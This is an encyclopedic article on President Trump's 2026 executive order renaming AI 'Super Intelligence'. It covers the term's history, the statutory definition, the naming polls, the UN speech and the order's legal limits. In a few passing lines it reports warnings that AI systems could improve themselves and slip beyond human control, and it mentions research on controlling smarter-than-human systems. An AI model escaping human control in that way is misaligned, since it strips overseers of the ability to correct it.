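# SI.gov and the Trump administration's renaming of AI as "super intelligence"

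## Artificial intelligence and superintelligence before the renaming

On 29 September 2026, in the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), President Donald Trump ordered the US executive branch to use "Super Intelligence", or "SI", instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI". In October the White House moved its AI website from AI.gov to SI.gov, and its science director, Michael Kratsios, presented the new name as a way to ease fears about jobs and safety. "Artificial intelligence" had been in use since 1955, and "superintelligence" was already a technical term with a much narrower meaning.

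Kratsios directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which Congress created in 1976 to advise the president on science and technology and to coordinate that work across agencies. He is also Assistant to the President for Science and Technology (Mills, 2026, *Trump Executive Order Bans "AI" for "Super Intelligence"*). Between Trump's two terms, he worked at Scale AI, which prepares training data for AI models.

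### Where "artificial intelligence" comes from

The term "artificial intelligence" comes from a 1955 funding proposal. John McCarthy, a young mathematician at Dartmouth College in New Hampshire, wanted the Rockefeller Foundation to pay for a summer of research with Marvin Minsky of Harvard, Nathaniel Rochester of IBM and Claude Shannon of Bell Labs, the founder of information theory. In *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) proposed that ten people work for two months from the conjecture that every feature of intelligence can in principle be "so precisely described that a machine can be made to simulate it". They hoped to find out how machines could use language, form concepts, solve problems that only people could then solve, and improve themselves. They thought a well-chosen group could make a significant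 advance on at least one of these in a summer.

Wikipedia's article *Dartmouth workshop* credits the workshop's proposal with introducing the term "artificial intelligence". McCarthy chose it partly to avoid the name "cybernetics", which belonged to a neighbouring field that already studied control and communication in machines and animals. Under that name, he would have had to accept the field's leading figure, Norbert Wiener, "as guru" or argue with him.

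Not everyone at Dartmouth liked the term "artificial intelligence." Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who brought a working theorem-proving program to the workshop, went on calling their research "complex information processing" for years. Arthur Samuel, who wrote an early checkers program that learned from play, told the historian Pamela McCorduck that "artificial" made people think there was something phony about the work. Trump made much the same complaint seventy years after the Dartmouth proposal.

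### The definition in US law

The Dartmouth proposal set out a research programme but no test for what counts as AI, and the field never agreed on one. The Mercatus Center's *What Is AI?* puts the number of definitions in the hundreds and expresses gratitude that Congress chose one. Congress did so in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, which became law on 1 January 2021. The definition, at 15 U.S.C. 9401(3), is two sentences long in the U.S. Code's *National Artificial Intelligence Initiative* (2024).

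The opening sentence defines AI as a "machine-based system", which excludes a committee following a checklist. The system works toward "a given set of human-defined objectives", so people decide what it is for. It can "make predictions, recommendations or decisions", and the "or" means that any one of these is enough. These outputs influence "real or virtual environments", which can include a factory floor, a video game or an inbox.

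The other sentence describes how such systems work. They take inputs from machines and from people and use them to do three things:

- (A) perceive an environment;
- (B) turn those perceptions into models "through analysis in an automated manner";
- (C) use "model inference to formulate options for information or action".

A model, here, is a compact description of the regularities in some data, and inference means running a new case through it.

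Part (B) is the only part of the definition that excludes much. Paragraph 11 of the same section of the code separately defines machine learning as an application of AI in which a system improves from data or experience without explicit programming. If machine learning is one application, Congress presumably had others in mind, such as programs that follow rules written by an engineer. But the engineer devised those rules, so it is hard to call that automated analysis. A lawyer could argue either way about whether a plain list of banned words counts as AI, but there is little doubt that a system that learns from data does.

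Take a spam filter of the sort that was common in the early 2000s. It starts from mail that users have already sorted. Suppose the word "refund" turns up in 8% of the spam and in 0.5% of the wanted mail. Then "refund" in a new message multiplies the odds that the message is spam by 8/0.5, or 16. The filter does the same for every other word and multiplies everything together:

odds of spam, given the words = (odds before reading) × (ratio for word 1) × (ratio for word 2) × …

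If the result passes a threshold, the message goes to the junk folder. The multiplication treats the words as independent, which they aren't, but the method still works tolerably. The filter is artificial intelligence under the federal statute. A person set its objective, which was to keep junk out. It reads incoming mail, which is perception in the statute's sense. Its table of word frequencies is a model that it built automatically, and the odds calculation is inference that yields an option for action. Moving the message is a decision that affects a virtual environment.

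A frontier chatbot, meaning one that runs on one of the most capable models of its day, meets the definition in the same way. It perceives the text a user types. Its model consists of billions of numerical weights, adjusted in training until they predict text well. At inference it predicts the next fragment of a word, adds that fragment to the text and predicts again. With access to a computer, it can also write and run software. The chatbot is far more capable than the filter, but paragraph 3 does not distinguish between them because it sets no minimum level of skill or generality and makes no comparison with people.

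This definition comes almost word for word from the Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Aspen Digital's *Lineage Entries* reproduces the OECD version, which has a further sentence about systems having "varying levels of autonomy" that Congress left out. In 2023 the OECD added "content" to the list of outputs, clearly to cover chatbots and image generators, while the American definition kept its original three. A chatbot still fits the American definition, since each fragment of its answer is a prediction, but the drafters plainly had other machines in mind.

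Section 9401's broad definition of AI has no threshold, so it doesn't go out of date as the technology improves, and both parties have found it convenient. President Biden's AI order of October 2023 adopted it. Trump revoked that order on 20 January 2025 and signed his own three days later. Counsel Stack's *Definitions* shows that Trump's order cites the same paragraph. Because the definition is so broad, singling out powerful systems requires another term. Biden's order used "dual-use foundation model" for models with at least tens of billions of parameters that perform highly, or could easily be modified to perform highly, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security. Section 9401 defines eleven terms, but superintelligence is not one of them.

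The September order left the statutory definition of AI unchanged for now, according to *AI by any other name?*, Dickey's analysis for the IAPP, a professional association for privacy and AI governance. "Super Intelligence" in a federal letter therefore means everything that definition covers, including old spam filters.

### From the "ultraintelligent machine" to superintelligence

The Dartmouth proposal gave self-improvement its own heading, under which McCarthy and his colleagues wrote that a truly intelligent machine would probably improve itself. Ten years later the British statistician I. J. Good, who had broken codes with Alan Turing during the Second World War, took the idea much further.

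Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) mostly discusses how brains might work and how to build something similar, which he expected to involve "vast artificial neural circuitry". Its best-known passage, a short one quoted in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's*, defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and those could design better ones still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell its makers how to keep it under control. He thought human survival depended on building the machine early.

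Good's argument has a gap. He wrote that the intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow, but the premise that a machine can design a better machine doesn't establish how much better the new one would be or how long the next round would take. If each improvement is harder to find than the last, progress could slow and level off. Good's definition describes where an explosion could start, but people still disagree about how fast it would be.

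*The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) brought Good's passage to a wider audience. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, used "singularity" to mean the point past which human affairs as we know them could not continue. He saw superhuman intelligence, rather than fast technical progress in general, as the essence of the singularity.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave "superintelligence" its standard meaning in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998). He defined it as an intellect that far outdoes the best human brains "in practically every field", and he counted social skills and general wisdom among those fields as well as scientific creativity. He left open what form it takes (a computer, a network of computers, even cultured brain tissue) and whether it is conscious.

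Bostrom also did not count a company or the scientific community as a superintelligence, although either can do things no individual can. He argued that they aren't intellects and that in many fields they perform worse than a single brain. For example, nobody can have a real-time conversation with the scientific community. His 2014 book, *Superintelligence*, has a slightly looser definition, which AISafety.info's *What is "superintelligence"?* quotes. It compares the intellect with humans in general rather than the best human brains, but still requires it to outdo human thinking by a wide margin "in virtually all domains of interest". AISafety.info draws the usual conclusion that a machine doesn't qualify just by being superhuman at chess.

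Superintelligence is roughly the top end of what the statute calls AI, but some forms of it may not fit the statute's definition. Bostrom's cultured brain tissue would hardly count as a machine-based system, and it might be unclear whether a superintelligent computer that had come to choose its own goals still had "human-defined objectives". The sharpest difference is that AI is a category of software that has existed for decades, while superintelligence is a level of ability.

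Writers on the subject usually put a stage between AI and superintelligence called artificial general intelligence, or AGI, meaning a machine with about the range of an ordinary person. Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?*, a review of Bostrom's book, illustrates that range with a person who plays various games, serves on a jury and plans for a retirement decades away. The reviewer describes the book as dealing with the aftermath of strong machine intelligence. In his 1998 paper, Bostrom also puts human-level AI first and considers how quickly superintelligence would follow.

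The line between AGI and superintelligence is blurry because neither term has a settled definition. OpenAI's 2018 charter defined AGI as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, which is already more than an ordinary person can do. *Levels of AGI*, a 2023 paper by Google DeepMind researchers, put both stages on one scale. It defines "competent" AGI as a general system that matches the median skilled adult across a wide range of tasks, and superintelligence as one that outperforms every human. On that scale, a machine that could do the work of a decent accountant, translator and paralegal could still be several levels below superintelligence. Where the systems of 2026 fall on the scale is disputed.

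### A company name and a sales pitch

For about twenty-five years, "superintelligence" was used mainly by philosophers, futurists and people worried about the end of the world. AI companies then began using the word, at first largely in Bostrom's sense. In May 2023, three leaders of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, published *Governance of superintelligence*, which proposed an international authority for the most powerful systems, modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. That July, OpenAI announced a "Superalignment" team to work out how people could control systems much smarter than themselves, and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured to date. OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024.

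One of its two leaders, OpenAI's co-founder Ilya Sutskever, left that month and in June started Safe Superintelligence Inc. with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. The company's name used "superintelligence" in its technical sense, for something that did not exist yet. The founders announced "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence", and said they would sell nothing else before building it. Investors soon valued the company in the billions of dollars.

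OpenAI's use of the term grew more promotional. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in September 2024 that superintelligence might be "a few thousand days" away. In January 2025 he wrote that the company was turning its aim toward "superintelligence in the true sense of the word", which implies that looser senses were already in use. By June 2025 he was describing OpenAI as first and foremost "a superintelligence research company", while its income came from chatbot subscriptions and access to its models.

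Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, went furthest. On 30 June 2025 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told staff that the company's AI groups would now form Meta Superintelligence Labs under Alexandr Wang, who had until then headed Scale AI, Kratsios's former employer. The new organisation included both long-term researchers and teams that built everyday products. A month later Zuckerberg promised "personal superintelligence" for everyone, an assistant that would know its user well and help with that user's goals, perhaps through a pair of glasses. This had little in common with Good's idea of a last invention. Microsoft set up a superintelligence team in November 2025, and its AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, used the term "humanist superintelligence".

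The administration applied the word to all of AI, which none of these companies had done. Even Meta, which used it for a whole division, was naming an ambition, and nobody in the industry used it for ordinary AI such as spam filters. About a week before the order, Croxton (2026) wrote in *'Super Intelligence'*, on the military news site Defense One, that Trump was attempting to rebrand AI with "an existing term of art". The administration writes the term as two capitalised words and researchers write it as one in lower case, but the difference is easy to lose. For example, the summary of Dickey's analysis, which the IAPP published the day after Trump signed the order, gives the government's new term as "superintelligence".

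## How President Trump chose the name, July 2025 to September 2026

Trump disliked the word "artificial" and took fourteen months to settle on a replacement. On 23 July 2025 he spoke at the Winning the AI Race summit in Washington, where his administration launched its AI Action Plan, a programme for speeding up American AI. The Washington Examiner's *Trump floats AI name change at technology summit* reports that he signed three executive orders on AI that evening and complained during his speech that the technology's name was "too artificial". He said he couldn't stand it and asked for someone to "straighten that out".

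The Daily Beast's *Now Trump Wants to Rename Artificial Intelligence to This* reports that Trump insisted he meant it after "disbelieving laughter" in the room. Hendrix (2026), in *Does the Trump Administration’s Campaign to Rebrand AI as ‘Super Intelligence’ Matter?*, quotes him as calling the technology "pure genius", which was closer to a compliment than a name to replace "artificial".

At the time, Hendrix took the remark for another improvisation. That was a reasonable guess because the plan Trump was there to launch had "AI" in its title. But in December 2025, Trump floated the phrase "supreme intelligence" while signing an order that directed the Justice Department to fight state AI laws.

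### The public argument in September 2026

By September 2026, the heads of two leading AI companies, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI, had called for slower AI development, according to ABC News' *AI CEOs to brief UN Security Council on Wednesday* (2026). Stan (2026), in *Trump renames AI 'super intelligence' at the UN*, reports that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's AI, told senators that Congress had about a year to act. Leaders of more than twenty countries called for binding safety measures. Neither the United States nor China signed the call, according to The New Indian Express' *Trump renames artificial intelligence as 'super intelligence', rejects international regulation of AI* (2026).

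AI was also a domestic problem for Trump, with midterm elections due on 3 November. Most Americans opposed building data centres near them, according to Raw Story's *Trump scrambles to fix 'supreme' poll as MAGA melts down* (2026), and he had accused the opponents of wanting to end up "backwards and poor". He also had no AI "czar" to speak for him. David Sacks had left that role after using up the days that a temporary government employee may serve.

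On 14 September, Trump wrote on Truth Social that the only guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", and that the country had one "in spades" (Novak, 2026, *This Was Trump's Big Week to Take Action on AI*). Five days later, he asked his followers what to call the technology.

### The Truth Social poll

Trump opened the poll on Saturday 19 September. He wrote that many people thought the words "Artificial Intelligence" were "inaccurate, and very ineloquent" (quoted in Kovac, 2026, *Trump rejects AI regulation, citing parallels with climate change in UN address*). The poll offered three replacements, "Superior Intelligence (SI)", "Extreme Intelligence (EI)" and "Supreme Intelligence (SI)", but no option to keep the old name.

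Some of Trump's religious supporters objected to "Supreme" because only God is the Supreme Intelligence, Raw Story reports. Trump withdrew the option on Sunday, after one day, but gave a different reason. He wrote that it was "losing badly", probably because it reminded people of the Supreme Court, which had ruled against some of his plans. He then started a new vote between "Superior" and "Extreme", and after about an hour "Superior" was slightly ahead. The first poll had drawn thousands of votes, according to The News International's *Trump reveals two final names he’s considering for AI* (2026), along with jokes about alternatives such as "American Intelligence", which would have kept the abbreviation "AI".

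On Tuesday Trump announced "Super Intelligence", which had been on neither of these ballots. Novak writes that the name won "after several polls and revisions" but gives no tally and describes no ballot with "Super" on it. Most likely Trump picked it himself, perhaps by shortening the front-runner, "Superior". His suggestions since July 2025 had all been forms of praise. The options never included a plain description such as "machine intelligence", which would also have got rid of "artificial".

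### The speech to the United Nations

Trump spoke to the UN General Assembly for 37 minutes on 22 September, on subjects that included Iran and Ukraine, according to The Straits Times' *Trump at UN* (2026). About half an hour in, he turned to AI and announced the new name in a sentence about regulation. Slashdot's *Trump Denounces Attempts to Control AI, Wants It Renamed 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) quotes him as saying that the United States "totally rejects" any "globalist scheme" for controlling the technology, which he said was "hereinafter officially called super intelligence".

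Trump argued that "artificial" made the technology "sound fake, and it is not fake". He said that from then on, all US documents "and hopefully the world's" would use "super", which he called a "much more accurate term". He also treated the announcement as a test of his influence. "Let's see if I have any power," he said. "Maybe I do and maybe I don't."

He then mocked the warnings about AI, claiming that the people who now said it would kill everyone were the same ones who had said global warming would do so within twelve years. Kovac points out that Trump's claim that climate change is a hoax is false. The comparison is also a poor fit for AI, because two of the people calling for restraint that month, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, made their living from the technology.

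Trump then said of the race with China that "whoever wins SI" wins, correcting himself after first saying "whoever wins AI". He said the United States was far ahead and that he would not "stifle growth" of something he called bigger than the Industrial Revolution. He said his government would encourage the technology, "not rein it in", and would watch it through the Department of Justice.

Stan could not find an official White House transcript that day, and news outlets' versions of the speech differed in places. But the lines about fakeness and accuracy are nearly the same in every version, so there is little doubt about the reasons Trump gave.

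### The first days of "SI"

Within hours of the speech, Michael Drager, a deputy assistant secretary of state, emailed the staff of the Bureau of International Organization Affairs, which runs the US missions to the UN and other multilateral bodies. The email, titled "Change in Nomenclature AI to SI", asked them to replace every reference to artificial intelligence in their "documents and positions" and to use "SI" in all remarks and press material. The Associated Press obtained the email, and ABC News carried the AP's story as *US diplomats told to use term ‘super intelligence’ not ‘artificial intelligence’* (2026). On 23 September it was unclear whether other bureaus or agencies had sent similar instructions. The AP added that the "AI Force" Trump had announced the previous weekend would probably have to become the "SI Force".

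The whole State Department followed in October with a cable that required "super intelligence" in all its official communications (DiMolfetta and Heckman, 2026, *State Department orders ‘super intelligence’ wording across all official communications*).

Hendrix reports that Michael Kratsios, the OSTP director, adopted the term the day after the speech, in remarks to the UN Security Council. The council was meeting about AI and security, and executives from three leading AI companies had come to brief it. BNN Bloomberg's *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026) describes warnings that AI systems could soon improve themselves and slip beyond human control. This is what many researchers mean by the risks of superintelligence, nearly the same word Kratsios was now using for AI in general.

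The Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, landed near Washington the same day for a state visit. Trump gave him a state dinner on Thursday 24 September, with Altman and Elon Musk among the guests. Xi spoke at the White House of a shared responsibility to keep AI "always under human control". Novak quotes the remark from the Washington Post with the old name, "artificial intelligence".

That week Sebastian Gorka, a Trump adviser, was on the conservative channel Newsmax when the anchor Ed Henry mentioned the "AI race". Gorka interrupted to correct him: "As of this week, it's Super Intelligence." At that point the rule existed only as a line in a speech and an email to one bureau. Trump made it policy for the whole executive branch in the September order, five days after a clip of the exchange circulated.

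### Trump's reasons

Trump's earliest reason for renaming AI was personal taste. In July 2025 he said he didn't like anything artificial, and at the UN he said "super" sounded much better.

In the September poll, Trump added accuracy as a reason for the change. That argument depends on taking "artificial" to mean "fake", as in artificial flowers. John McCarthy's field uses the word more as in artificial light, which is real light that people have made. Both senses are ordinary English, and Arthur Samuel had made the same complaint, so Trump had a point. But his objection applies only to the word "artificial". Using "super" requires a separate claim about how capable the technology is, and Trump offered little support for that at the UN beyond calling it "amazing".

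On 4 December 2026, Trump still gave accuracy as his reason for the name. "It's not artificial, it's super," he said (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). He added that it might sometimes be "too super" and that "we have to be a little bit careful with that".

Dominance is harder to count as a reason, because Trump did not say that a new name would help the United States beat China. But he repeatedly linked the two. When he discussed America.gov, a new federal information site, he repeated that whoever wins Super Intelligence wins, and said there would probably be no second place. Hendrix connects the renaming to Trump's "obsession with maintaining a dominant posture" and to the AI Action Plan, which set the goal of "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". This is a guess about motive, but a reasonable one, because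 "superior" and "supreme", which Trump also tried as names, are words about rank.

In these remarks, Trump did not give easing public fear as a reason for the new name, and he ridiculed people who were afraid of AI. He argued for "super" on the grounds that the old name made the technology sound less impressive than it is, which was unlikely to reassure anyone who already found it frightening. Kratsios did not present the name as a way to calm the public until October.

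### Critics and the administration's answer

Novak complained that Trump had a rare chance that week to do something about AI safety and used it to rename AI instead. The leaders of both AI powers and some of the people building the technology were at the same dinner, and Novak thought Trump should have had them work out safeguards. Novak called the renaming a "stupid distraction" and attributed it to the thrill Trump gets from dictating language. The Gulf of Mexico had already become the Gulf of America, Lake Ontario had become Lake America, and the Department of Defense had become the Department of War.

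Lance Ulanoff made a different criticism in TechRadar, which Stan summarises. Ulanoff argued that the real message of the UN speech was that Trump does not want AI regulated at home or abroad. Stan agreed that the headlines focused on the name rather than the policy in the sentences around it.

Ulanoff's version fits the record better. Trump had a policy, which was to leave the industry mostly alone. He had stated it on 14 September, before there was any poll, and he made little effort to hide it at the UN. Novak's "all he did was rename it" also turned out to be too strong. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had already spoken of a "notification mechanism" for the US and China to tell each other about AI incidents that affect national security. On 25 September, Novak found its status unclear. After the summit, the US announced a channel of this kind and a regular dialogue on AI, as Axios reported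 that month in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. These modest steps are safety policy of a sort, though they don't bind any company.

Trump gave most of the administration's response to the critics. He argued at the UN that slowing down would give up the country's lead over China, and he promised that the United States would keep leading "safely and responsibly". He said that if something went wrong, the Department of Justice and other law enforcement agencies would "rein things in". He also said the department had already acted "very powerfully" on the subject, but he didn't name a case.

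The weakness of this answer is that prosecutors can't require safety tests unless a law does. They can punish a company whose system helps someone commit a crime, and sometimes they can get a court to stop it. Some of the laws that might require such tests were coming from the states, but in December 2025 Trump had told the Department of Justice itself to fight state AI laws.

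## What the executive order of 29 September 2026 requires

Trump signed the September order a week after his UN speech, on the day he and House Speaker Mike Johnson hosted a summit of technology executives. The executives signed an accord of their own that day, which *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (Compton, 2026) treats as separate from the order. The White House posted the order and a fact sheet online. The order appeared on 2 October in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal (91 FR 63129). The law firm Wiley gives the order's number as 14434 in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026).

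Nearly all of the order is about which words officials use. One clause starts a process that could change the law as well.

### The stated reasons

*Trump signs executive order banning the term 'AI' in favour of 'SI'* (Kitson, 2026) quotes the main part of the order's short rationale. According to the order, federal terminology "should reflect the transformative capabilities of these technologies" and the opportunities they create for Americans, and "super intelligence" "more appropriately captures the promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities" of the technology.

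This is Trump's argument from the UN that the name is accurate, in more formal language. But at the UN he said the technology was already amazing, while the order also relies on its promise and potential. Those are weak grounds for calling a name accurate, because having the potential to become something is different from being it.

*Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the White House also argued in its fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence* (2026), that the old name implies the tools merely copy human thinking. This argument has some historical basis, since the Dartmouth proposal did describe making a machine "simulate" intelligence, but it is less convincing as a description of how people use the term today.

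After the two ballots of 19 and 20 September, Trump held another on Truth Social, between "super intelligence" and "superior intelligence". "Super" won 65% of more than 50,000 votes. Kitson places this vote before Trump settled on the name, while Stanciuc places it after the UN speech. If Stanciuc is right, Trump had already announced the name when his followers voted for it. Stanciuc adds that the order cites no consultation other than this vote.

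### The rule and where it applies

Under the order's central clause, the executive branch "shall use" the new terms in place of the old ones and "will not acknowledge the usage of" the old ones "in any applicable setting", as quoted in Inside the Suits' *The government stops saying AI* (2026).

The "shall use" half is clear enough. The other half is strange, and what it requires depends on how literally officials read it. On a mild reading, they stop writing "AI", even in "SI (formerly AI)". On a strict reading, they would act as if nobody had used the old words, and might return a letter that asks about artificial intelligence.

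The strict reading of the order conflicts with the Freedom of Information Act, which requires an agency to process a request for records if the request reasonably describes them. A request for "all emails about artificial intelligence" meets that standard, and most of the emails will contain that phrase, so an agency that refused to acknowledge it would break the law. Only the mild reading can be followed in every case, though an official is free to go further and correct people in meetings.

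The rule covers letters, press material and other public communications, websites, reports, policy papers and other documents that are not statutes. It applies "to the maximum extent permitted by law", so an official who uses the words "artificial intelligence" where a statute requires them has not disobeyed the president. Presidents routinely put such phrases into orders, so Stanciuc reads a lot into this one by taking it as an admission that the order may not reach very far.

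The order gives agencies no date for the switch. Inside the Suits, which has tracked government web pages since the signing, concludes that a page still using "AI" does not violate the order, so counting such pages shows how quickly agencies are switching, not whether they are complying. On the day the order appeared in the Federal Register, the menu on the White House home page still read "Lead the World in AI".

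### A new name with the old definition

For the purposes of the order, "Super Intelligence" covers whatever 15 U.S.C. 9401(3) defines as artificial intelligence, spam filters included.

The drafters sensibly borrowed the definition from the statute. A new definition would have forced every agency to decide which of its systems were "super" and which were only "artificial", and there would have been no permitted name for the second group. Borrowing the definition also meant using the old term to define the new one, so the order was the first document to use "artificial intelligence" after the term was banned.

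Federal law also defines AI in the defence authorisation act for 2019, which lists several kinds of system, and some later statutes use that definition instead of the one in section 9401. One of them is the Advancing American AI Act of 2022, which requires agencies to keep an inventory of the ways they use AI. An agency that now calls this document an "SI inventory" will be applying a term that Trump tied to section 9401 to an inventory based on the 2019 definition. In practice the two definitions overlap so heavily that few systems would meet only one of them, though those few could lead to legal disputes.

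### What the order leaves alone

Agencies need not rewrite anything already issued. According to Wiley, existing regulations, presidential actions, contracts, grants and technical documents keep the old words until the president, an agency or Congress takes further action.

The order doesn't require agencies to start amending their regulations to use the new name, which saves them a lot of work. Agencies write regulations, but these have the force of law, and changing one usually means publishing a proposal, taking comments and publishing a final version. Agencies can often skip the comments when only a name is changing, but they would still have to find each passage and publish the amendment.

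A company that signed a contract in 2025 to supply "artificial intelligence services" has a right to what that phrase meant at the time. The government can usually make a purely clerical change to a contract on its own, but a change that affects the company's rights or duties generally needs the company's consent or a clause that allows it. Leaving the old words in existing contracts avoids a dispute over which kind of change the new term would be.

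Wiley expects the new term to appear in future solicitations (the documents that invite companies to bid), guidance and other procurement material. A contractor could then have an older contract for AI and a newer one for SI that cover the same software. Wiley also warns of a growing gap between federal language and the language of state laws, international standards and companies' own compliance programmes. Dickey similarly advises that companies need a way to handle two sets of terms that will often, but not always, refer to the same software. The safest approach is probably to state in each document which definition applies.

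### The science adviser's sixty days

The order gave Kratsios, as the president's science adviser, 60 days to send Trump proposed legislation. He was to consult the heads of other agencies as appropriate. The package had to include a federal definition of Super Intelligence and deal with possible changes to the existing statutory definition of AI, along with any further executive action needed to put the new definition to use. Sixty days from the signing was 28 November, a Saturday. (What became of the draft belongs to the story of Congress and the new name.)

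This is the only part of the order with a deadline, and the only part that could lead to a change in what the government regulates or pays for. Kratsios has broadly two options. He could keep the text of section 9401(3) and change only the term it defines. Congress would then also have to amend the other laws that use the old term, but nothing of substance would change. Or he could write a new definition with a threshold, so that "Super Intelligence" meant only highly capable systems. That would fit the ordinary sense of the words better, but it would be riskier. If the new definition replaced the old one, every programme and duty that depends on section 9401(3) would be narrowed to those systems.

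Wiley expects the draft to build on Kratsios's speech to the UN Security Council on 23 September, in which he opposed new international governance structures and described American work on model testing, cybersecurity and law enforcement. The firm also names the laws most likely to need adjusting, including the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act and the CHIPS and Science Act, a 2022 law that funds chip factories and research. The list of laws is a more useful guide than the speech, which describes policies but doesn't help a drafter define the technology.

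### Three cases

If the Department of Energy writes a web page in mid-October 2026 about software that predicts faults in the power grid, it should use "Super Intelligence" or "SI" throughout, because the page is a new public communication on a website and no statute dictates its wording. If the page mentions funding from the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act, the act's name stays, because Congress chose it and the department can't change it. It is less clear how the rule applies to a page from 2024 on the same site. The department had already issued that page, which suggests that it can stay as it is, but the rule also covers websites, and agencies often revise their pages. The natural reading is that the old page can stay unchanged until someone next edits it.

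The AI Action Plan of July 2025 keeps its title because the White House issued it fourteen months before the order. As a policy document, it would fall under the rule if it were new, and a second edition in 2027 would presumably be called the SI Action Plan. Meanwhile, officials will have to cite the existing plan in letters and speeches, and they can hardly do so without writing "AI". The White House used the term when it cited the plan in its fact sheet for the order.

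The clearest limit on the order is that Trump can't rename the National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee. Congress provided for the committee in 15 U.S.C. § 9414(a), and the definitions reproduced in Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. § 9401* use its full name. The same statute requires a National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Office within OSTP, overseen by the official in charge of finding a legal definition for "SI". Staff there could use "SI" in the body of a letter, but the letterhead should keep the statutory name.

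An agency can change a name it created itself. In June 2025, for example, the Commerce Department renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation without an act of Congress. The State Department's October cable makes a similar distinction. DiMolfetta and Heckman report that it applies the new term to emails, speeches, websites and official titles but preserves legal language and historical records.

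### How the fact sheet renamed the past

The White House's fact sheet is less careful and applies the new name to earlier policies. Inside the Suits noticed that it refers to a "National Super Intelligence Policy Framework" from March 2026, six months before anyone in the government used that name. It also refers to the "SI policies" of the Biden administration, which had left office twenty months before the order. Three months earlier, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) had called the same policies Biden's "overreaching and harmful AI policies".

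The exemption for older documents doesn't forbid this. It lets an old document keep its wording, but a fact sheet written in September 2026 is a new document, so the rule applies to its text. "SI policies" is therefore correct under the order, though odd. Changing the name of the March framework is harder to defend, because someone who searches for the new title won't find it on the original. The Action Plan kept its title in the same fact sheet, so the White House had evidently not settled on a rule for such names.

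### Why an order can change the words but not the law

An executive order is a written instruction from the president telling executive-branch officials to do something, or to stop doing it, on a matter of "policy or management" (Ballotpedia, *Executive Order*). How officials word their letters is a matter of management, so Trump could regulate it without permission from Congress. An official who ignores the rule answers to a superior, as with any other office instruction.

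Statutes are different. Under the Constitution, enacting or amending one requires both houses of Congress to pass a bill and present it to the president. The Supreme Court applied this rule strictly in *Clinton v. City of New York* (1998), when it struck down a law that let the president cancel individual spending items after signing the bill that contained them. The Court held that cancelling part of a statute amounts to amending it, which the president can't do alone even with Congress's permission. If Trump replaced "artificial" with "super" in section 9401, he would also be amending a statute alone, and without Congress's permission.

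Executive orders usually also contain a clause that protects powers Congress has given to particular agencies. Trump's June 2026 order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, has one. The clause is meant to stop anyone from reading a general presidential instruction as a repeal of a specific duty in a statute.

### The Gulf of America and the Department of War

Trump had already renamed several things by executive order this term. His orders on the Gulf of Mexico and the Department of Defense had different legal bases.

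Trump ordered the change from Gulf of Mexico to Gulf of America on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, under authority that Congress had already granted. Since 1947, federal law has given the Secretary of the Interior, together with a Board on Geographic Names, the job of standardising the place names that the federal government uses. Trump told the secretary to use that power within 30 days to rename the part of the gulf between the American coast and the sea boundary with Mexico and Cuba, and to update the government's official database of names. The new name became the official federal one, but Mexico and private mapmakers remained free to use other names.

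No such statute applied to the Department of Defense, whose name Congress had set in 1949. So Trump's order of 5 September 2025 made "Department of War" a secondary title. The department could use it in official correspondence, public communications, ceremonies and non-statutory documents, but the statutory name would remain controlling until Congress changed it. The order also gave the secretary 60 days to recommend how to make the change permanent, including any legislation needed.

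The September order appears to be modelled on the War order. It covers much the same list of documents, also leaves the wording of statutes alone, and sets the same 60-day deadline for a proposal to Congress. But it is stricter with officials. It makes the new name compulsory and bars the executive branch from acknowledging the old one, whereas the War order allowed a second name alongside the first and required agencies to accommodate it. The September order has no more legal force than the War order, and less than the Gulf order, because Congress has never given anyone in the executive branch a general power to standardise the names of technologies.

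Trump seemed to want more than the order requires. In a Truth Social post on 27 October, he asked when The Wall Street Journal would switch from "AI" to "SI" and wrote of the older term that "we will be officially BANNING the term" in all relevant documents "and everything else". EconoTimes' *Trump Pledges to Ban ‘AI’ Term, While Existing Order Covers Federal Agencies* (2026) points out that the post left unclear whether he meant to go beyond the federal government. He couldn't do so by executive order. The First Amendment protects a newspaper's choice of words, and the September order binds no company, state or private citizen. The White House can apply pressure informally, as it did in February 2025 when it shut Associated Press reporters out of some events because the news agency kept writing "Gulf of Mexico". Within the government, Trump could order agencies to revise the older documents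 that the September order spared, or to use the new term in every future contract.

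## The federal AI website, from AI.gov in 2019 to SI.gov in October 2026

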